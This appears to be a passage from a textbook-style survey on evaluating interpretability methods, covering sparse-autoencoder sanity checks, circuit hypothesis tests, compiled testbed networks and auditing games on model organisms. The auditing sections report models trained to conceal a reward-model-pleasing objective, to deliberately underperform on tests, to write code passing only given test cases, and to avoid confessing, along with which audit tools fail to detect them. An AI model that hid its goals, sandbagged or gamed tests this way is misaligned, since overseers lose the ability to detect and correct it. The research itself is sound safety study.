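Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 26 points instead of 5, so it is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Neither accuracy nor selectivity shows that the network uses that information. A probe for tails in the cat network could be highly selective even though the tail never changes the cat score.

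### Features that the researchers made themselves

Sparse autoencoders have had the most thorough tests of this kind. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial activations, so that they knew which features an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up a few of them:

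*x* = *b*₁*c*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*c*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*₃₂₀₀*c*₃₂₀₀*f*₃₂₀₀

Here *f* is a feature's direction, *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and *c* is a random strength, usually around 1. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs were set to match the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Nobody could do this for a real model, because the true numbers are unknown.

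The four types of SAE differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so one activation can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns a set of nested dictionaries.

The usual measure of success is explained variance:

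1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean. Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, so they could also check whether each feature had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

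| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much more common than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the uneven case, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally count as a good result. The chance that a feature was present ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of the features therefore account for about 55% of all the activity in the data, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone. The SAEs recovered almost only the common features.

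That can't be the reason in the equal case, where no feature matters more than another. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained roughly two-thirds of the variance, even though almost all their directions were wrong. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations come close to any given activation.

The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. TopK lost this advantage in their tests on a real language model, so it would be premature to conclude that everyone should use it.

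### Freezing part of the SAE

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that could learn only in part. An SAE's encoder (*W*₁ in the earlier equations) determines which inputs activate each latent, and its decoder (*W*₂) contains the latents' directions. The three baselines were:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
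- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what activates each latent, apart from a threshold that the SAE can learn. The directions also learn.

They trained these with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Besides explained variance, they used three common measures of whether an SAE has found real features. For interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For probing, they took the single latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and classified new texts with it. For editing, they moved latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris"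 to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

The baselines came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all of this. These are the results for BatchTopK:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
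| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across all the models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is therefore too strong, though the gaps are much smaller than one would expect between learned and random features.

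The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails on the first measure and succeeds on the second, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a frozen version explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because both scores are close to 0.5, their similarity mostly shows that neither could edit the model.

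The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start, which the limit allows, and 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to that start. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with the new direction to about 0.3. The probing score then fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, still not far below the trained SAE.

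Random parts do so well at probing partly because there are tens of thousands of latents. A few will separate positive from negative reviews by luck, and the test uses the best one. Guessing would score 0.50, so the trained SAE gained 22 points over chance and the frozen decoder gained 19.

### SAEs on language models that have learned nothing

The frozen SAEs still used activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to recognise the words that activate it.

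In the smallest models, latents from the trained version were easier to describe than latents from the random versions, but in the largest models the scores were similar. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so that even the input had no consistent pattern. Scores in this control were close to chance.

The contrast with the control suggests where the readable latents come from. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives "cat" as the same list of numbers every time. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying by a set of weights preserves this kind of structure. If an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which features are present and *D* holds their directions, then

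*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*.

The same features are present afterwards, in new directions. For example, arbitrary weights in the cat network might turn (*p*, *q*) into (*q*, 3*q* − *p*). The ears' direction (2, 1) then becomes (1, 1), and the tail's direction (−1, 2) becomes (2, 7). A photograph with both goes from (1, 3) to (3, 8), which is still the sum of the two directions. An SAE could find the ears and tail even though nobody trained these weights. Real networks also have steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in small simulations the structure remained after those steps too.

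A network with random weights is a fair baseline for testing whether a latent shows what the model learned, but not for testing whether the latent responds to a real property of the text, because latents from a random network can respond to such properties too.

When two scores tie in such a comparison, the score isn't evidence that learning produced the result, but the trained SAE's latents may still be meaningful. Similarly, if students who skipped a course pass the exam as often as students who attended, the exam is useless for finding out who learned something, even though some of those who attended may have learned a great deal. Both teams interpret their own results this way. Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

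Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did separate trained models from random ones, the number of different words that activate each latent. In random models, most latents responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In trained models, the latents in later layers responded to more varied words, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. They regard this measure as preliminary. They also cite 2024 work by Karvonen and others, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

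### Whether the same latents come back

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

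By this rule, two SAEs on Pythia 160M with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that a researcher using another seed would have found meaningful. Agreement between SAEs decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Older ReLU SAEs were also more stable than TopK SAEs, and previous studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred.

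Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated, for each latent in one of them,

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a similar latent) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. This isn't directly comparable with 30% or 42%, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule were different. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

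Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. They tested the two kinds separately, and removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for the fact that these are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns: 39% of their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

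They also argue that the unstable latents aren't just noise, because those from different seeds pointed in different directions but covered much the same subspace. In the same way, you can describe any position in a field using north and east, or using north-east and north-west. The argument is plausible, but by one measure of dimension the subspace took up about 60% of the space of activations, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal.

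This defence helps someone who wants to know which region of the activations carries information, but it gives less support to the claim that latent 5,000 represents a concept, because another SAE may divide the same region differently.

### Changing the size of the dictionary or the amount of data

Researchers choose the dictionary size, and that choice also changes the findings. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a technique they call stitching. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. They found both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were missing some information.

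A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one missed, but it can also merge features that the smaller one kept separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for every combination, and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement even if the model treats colour and shape separately, for the same reason that it favoured a combined latent for ears and tail.

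To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a new SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. The new SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should try several SAE sizes and use whichever suits the task. This is sensible for building a tool, but it means that the list of features depends partly on what the researcher wants to do with it.

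Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, these shares of latents matched the reference:

| Training data | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
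| 5 million tokens | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million tokens | 28.9% | 47.3% |

On the usual scores, however, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, and probing was sometimes better than with 500 million. So two SAEs can get nearly the same scores while having few latents in common, which is another reason not to treat a good score as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

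Even these shares may overstate how often SAEs agree independently. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 in each, for instance). That would be an unlikely coincidence among thousands of positions if the SAEs had started from different random weights. They probably started from the same weights, and if so, some pairs may match because neither latent moved far from its starting point.

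Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows. But the proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary and that training gets close to it. The other experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions.

### Why a stable result can still be wrong

Runs can agree for reasons other than being correct, most obviously because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. They suspect that the shared seed explains why other researchers could match latents so well between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

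Different seeds remove that problem, but the runs still share an objective and a dataset, so they can all make the same error. In the cat network, the combined latent for ears and tail could appear in every one of 96 SAEs, although the network uses only the ears. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs recovered the common features in artificial data but missed the rare ones, and more runs would probably miss the same ones.

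An investigator can also select for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and built a new SAE from them, which reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This helps if she wants a dictionary that a colleague can reproduce, but it would discard rare features that only a few runs had found, which might well include one for a hidden rule about floor-buffing.

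Repeated runs are better at exposing bad findings than at confirming good ones. If a latent disappears with a new seed, the investigator shouldn't describe it as one of the model's basic units. If it reappears, she has ruled out that it was an accident of the first seed, but she still needs a causal test.

### Testing a circuit against chance

Researchers can ask the same questions about circuits, and a statistical test puts a number on the answer. The researcher states a *null hypothesis* and calculates how likely her results, or more extreme ones, would be if it were true. If that probability is very low, she rejects the hypothesis. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests, each of which assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against it:

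- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to do better than each other on a random example. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model has no statistical relationship with the full model's. If what remains still does better on the examples that the full model finds easy, something relevant is left outside the circuit.
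- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that a given connection in the circuit matters. To decide what counts as mattering, Shi and colleagues add random connections to the circuit and measure how much changes when they remove those again.

They applied the tests to two circuits that people had written into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
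|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing the documentation of a piece of code) | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than (giving a war an end date later than its start) | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object circuit, probably the most studied of these, failed every test. Its failure on the independence test fits what Wang and colleagues found about backup heads, since a model with spare ways to do a task can keep doing it after losing the main one.

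The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every example would fail, while one that did much better on half the examples and much worse on the rest would pass, even though the second doesn't behave like the model. Passing any of the three tests means only that the researchers didn't find enough evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with a small sample.

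Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, in which the researcher has to find evidence for the circuit. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at most 90% of random circuits do. Suppose the researcher draws 100 random circuits and hers does better than 98 of them. If her circuit were better than exactly 90% of all random circuits, she would get a result at least this good only about 0.2% of the time, so she can reject the null hypothesis.

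According to Shi and colleagues, the discovered circuits were far from random by this standard but had room for improvement. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well the circuit approximated the model. How impressive it is to beat random circuits depends on which ones the researcher draws. A small random set of connections usually can't do the task at all, so almost any sensible circuit would beat it. Random circuits that contain most of the network are much harder to beat.

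## Testing methods on models with a planted answer

A circuit can beat most random circuits and still be the wrong one. To find out how often a method is right, researchers can run it on a system whose answer they already know because they built the system or planted the answer in it. They score the method on that system and then argue that it would do about as well on ordinary models. Scoring the method is fairly easy, but the argument is harder to make because it assumes that the test system resembles ordinary models in every way that affects the method.

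### A microprocessor as a test subject

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used this strategy to test neuroscience methods. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, because engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions. Others had already photographed the chip and simulated its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, then applied standard methods for analysing brains.

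One method was to disable transistors one at a time and check whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with that game, but a researcher might report the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong as "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly showed that the game needed them, but not what they do.

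Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined is directly involved in setting brightness. A statistical test of which parts of the chip influence each other correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

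Jonas and Kording could recognise these errors only because they knew how the chip works. They admit that a game uses many functions at once, and that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They accept that a brain isn't a processor, but doubt that methods which can't explain a simple processor would work on a brain. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting a method that fails on the chip, but it gives less reason to trust one that passes, since brains could be hard to explain in ways the chip isn't.

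### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers who study neural networks can use a test system that is itself a neural network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx", it works like this:

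| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes whether each letter is an x, and an attention head averages the results. The activation at each position contains 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the letter is an x, and one holds the fraction. The researcher knows what every number means and which components matter, so a method is wrong if it reports that the network stores the fraction anywhere else.

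Compiled networks have a more complete answer key than any other test system, but they look very different from trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has a direction to itself. Trained networks probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, so their features have to overlap. A method that did well on compiled networks just by finding the nonzero weights would be useless on a trained network.

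Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more natural by training a matrix to compress the activations into fewer numbers. The network that counts x's needed only 6 numbers instead of 14 to perform as well as before. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its internal computation changed, even though it stayed nearly perfectly accurate. The original had a separate slot for each position an item could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number, so the program was no longer an exact answer key. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

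### Networks trained to match a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks in the usual gradual way but forced them to follow a known circuit. They began with an existing technique, interchange intervention training, in which the researcher first assigns each step of a program to an attention head or MLP. To train the network to have a high IIA, she repeatedly runs interchange interventions on these components and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the program's predictions.

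This technique has a gap, because it never tests the components that have no assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three components:

A = 3*x* + 2, B = *x*, C = −*x*.

Only A has an assigned step. For an input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If the researcher copies A from a run with an input of 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is what the program predicts, so the network passes. But if she copies only B from that run, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the answer even though it isn't in the supposed circuit.

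Gupta and colleagues closed this gap by also swapping the unassigned components during training and penalising any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap, of either kind of component, had the right effect on inputs held back for checking. Of the 86 networks in the whole collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

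A high IIA is better evidence here than in a search for an alignment, because the researcher fixes the alignment map before training, which keeps it from acting as a lookup table. The guarantee covers only which heads and MLPs the answer depends on, not how each one works internally. Unassigned components can still add a constant to the output, and they might do more on inputs unlike the training inputs.

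The weights of these networks look much more like ordinary weights than compiled ones do. Removing components that ACDC had rejected also affected these networks more like ordinary networks than it did compiled ones. But each network does only one small task, so it has too few features for them to overlap much. The indirect-object network has only 6 layers with 4 heads each, far fewer than GPT-2 small.

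Known circuits did help Gupta and colleagues compare methods. ACDC, which prunes a network's connections, found the right components significantly more often than an older method, subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits people had worked out by hand, had left this unclear.

A researcher who trains a test network freely can't be sure that it learned the algorithm she intended, as the compressed sorting network shows. Forcing it to learn a particular algorithm avoids this problem, but the result may not resemble anything ordinary training would produce.

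### Auditing games

Nobody can write a program that does everything a large language model does, so researchers who want to test methods on such models plant a behaviour instead of an algorithm. They call the resulting model a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. The correct answer is a description of the behaviour, such as "it flatters users", so a method can score well without explaining how the model produces it.

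In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the planted behaviour try to find it. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, and to conceal this. They then had four teams investigate the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams discovered the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders along with several other techniques, so their success doesn't show that they needed the autoencoders. In another 2025 game, Taylor and others found that *black-box* access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

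People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

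- They planted the behaviour with 3,000 example conversations that displayed it, or with 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- They taught the model to hide the behaviour by imitating answers that gave nothing away, or by a stricter method that also penalised answers that did.

This produced 56 models. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the guesses was right, which is easier than naming the behaviour in one attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

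| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the agent supplies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

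The three best tools were all black-box. *White-box* tools, which also use a model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering for honesty did particularly badly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

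However, the ranking depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. Those documents described the model's own hidden behaviour, so the model may just be generating another one. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Like these models, a model that developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training probably wouldn't have been trained on thousands of documents describing it.

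The results also depend on how well the agent uses each tool. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could continue raw text without a helper, it never tried to. One model's hidden behaviour was to write code that works only on the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems in this model, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A more capable agent might narrow the gap, so low scores for white-box tools don't show that their output contains nothing useful.

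### The elicitation confounder

When a white-box tool does help, the improvement may have little to do with the model's internals. One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder surfaced features about regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with a tool that also helped it ask the right question, without looking inside the model. This tool let the agent supply the opening words of the model's answers, using prompts from a helper model.

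*Pando* calls this the *elicitation confounder*: a white-box tool can seem to reveal something hidden in the model when better questions would have revealed it too. To state this precisely, let D be the examples of the model's behaviour that an investigator has, V what the model says about its reasons, and W the tool's output. She wants to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

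0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y when she already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what she could learn from the examples and the model's explanation, I is 0 and the best possible accuracy can't improve. If I is 0.02 nats, the improvement is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

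To control how much the model's own explanation gives away, the experimenters trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy learned a random decision tree that answers yes or no from up to four of ten listed facts. The questions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates its policy. Suppose a tree recommends a car if it is new and cheap. The experimenters trained models to explain themselves in one of three ways:

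- **Faithful:** the model gives its real reasons, such as the car's condition and price.
- **Misleading:** the model makes the same decisions but confidently gives reasons from a different tree, such as the car's colour and number of seats.
- **None:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.

The investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 was given ten inputs with the studied model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for those inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the studied model's answers to the other 90 inputs in the test.

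The tools included two *gradient methods*, which estimate how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if part of the input changed slightly. One was a plain gradient and the other was a refinement called relevance patching. Another tool, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of a network into words as if they came from the last layer. Average accuracy was:

| Information in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
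|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because…" or "no, because…" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gave its real reasons, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. When it gave no reasons or false ones, the gradient methods did best, improving on the examples alone by about 3 to 5 points. They also helped when the model gave its real reasons, but an investigator wouldn't need them then. The other white-box tools made little difference or did slightly worse than the examples alone.

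Another baseline makes the gradient result harder to interpret. A program without access to the model's internals assumed that the rule was a decision tree, generated many trees that fit the ten examples, and took a majority vote. Its accuracy was 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, close to that of the gradient methods. GPT-5.1 therefore wasn't getting everything it could from the examples, and a tool might have helped it partly by highlighting patterns that were already there. The formula can't rule this out, because it applies only to the best possible predictor.

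The gradient methods did provide some information of their own. The experimenters scored how well each agent identified the facts that a rule uses, and an agent scored 100% if it named all of them and no others. In models without explanations, the agent with relevance patching scored 78%, compared with 68% for the one with the voting program and 62% for the one with only the examples. Identifying the facts better didn't always lead to better predictions. For rules that used four facts, the agent with relevance patching identified the facts much better than the agent with only the examples, but every agent's predictions were between 56% and 61% accurate, probably because the agents couldn't recover the exact thresholds.

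A further analysis suggests why the other tools did badly. In the car models, whether the rule used a fact accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores that relevance patching gave to facts, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Which fact was being scored (brand or colour, for instance) accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens was mostly detecting what the input mentioned, like a probe for tails in the cat network.

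Finally, the experimenters had Claude Code try to build a better investigator. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points. The experimenters argue that white-box tools that perform poorly on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This assumes that the planted rules are no harder for the tools to find than behaviours from ordinary training, which is questionable if planting a rule damages the model.

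### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much a tool's score depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways, using example conversations, documents that contained it, or pairs of answers in which the better answer showed it. For each kind of data, they trained some models on that data alone and others on an equal mix of that data and unrelated text.

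The seventh method, which Szablewski and colleagues call *integrated* training, was more realistic. Developers usually train a chat model on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it, and the researchers rewrote part of that stage to include the quirk. The other methods all add the quirk to a finished model.

A quirk that appears more often is presumably easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. Nearly every model's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. They also checked that a language model could rarely guess the quirk from ordinary outputs alone. It could guess the quirk for a group of submarine models, which they left out of their main results.

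Across 61 models, the tools' success still varied widely between models that showed the same quirk equally often. The integrated models were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Otherwise, no training method consistently produced easy or hard models, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Retraining the cake models with their data in a different order made little difference, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the results.

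Submarine models trained on artificial conversations were harder to interpret than those trained on conversations from existing collections, although both kinds mentioned submarines equally often. Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made almost no difference in four. Minder and others had earlier found that such mixing reliably hid the traces of training.

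The largest differences came from *distillation*, in which a new model learns from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 such students, again matching how often they showed the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk this often:

| Model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
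| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

These tests used model diffing, which makes a quirk easier to find but requires the model's original version, which an auditor may not have. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the special training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in a model trained directly on it. A student model learns the quirk from more natural answers, so it may not pick up that trace.

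A benchmark that planted every quirk with example conversations could therefore make activation oracles look much better than one that used distillation would. The scores on the student models aren't necessarily the right ones, since a model can be harder to audit without being more like an ordinary model. The study also used only small models, with about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food may be encoded quite differently from an intention to sabotage a test.

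### Damage from planting

Planting a behaviour through intensive training can also distort a test, because it can damage the model's other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this problem in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. In one example, they compared two of the cake models, both of which showed the false beliefs about 71% of the time. One answered an ordinary question normally, while the other kept repeating itself.

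They propose checking that a model organism shows the behaviour only when it should, keeps its general knowledge and conversational ability, and writes and computes much as it did before. By these standards, many of the models from the decision-tree benchmark had changed a lot. Eighty of the models trained without explanations kept, on average, 86% of the original model's conversation score but only 47% of its natural reasoning score. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision, which puts an investigator who relies on asking at a disadvantage.

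Wang and colleagues retrained these 80 models with the same decision trees, using pairs of better and worse answers, and the models recovered much of what they had lost. The logit lens's results improved most on the models that had improved most in general knowledge and conversation. Its poor results in the original benchmark may therefore reflect damage to the models as well as a weakness of the method. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the quirk models, the logit lens again worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

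This seems to conflict with the finding that more realistic integrated models were often harder to interpret. But a model can be realistic because researchers planted the behaviour in a natural way or because the rest of the model still works normally. It can have one kind of realism without the other, and each may affect a tool differently.

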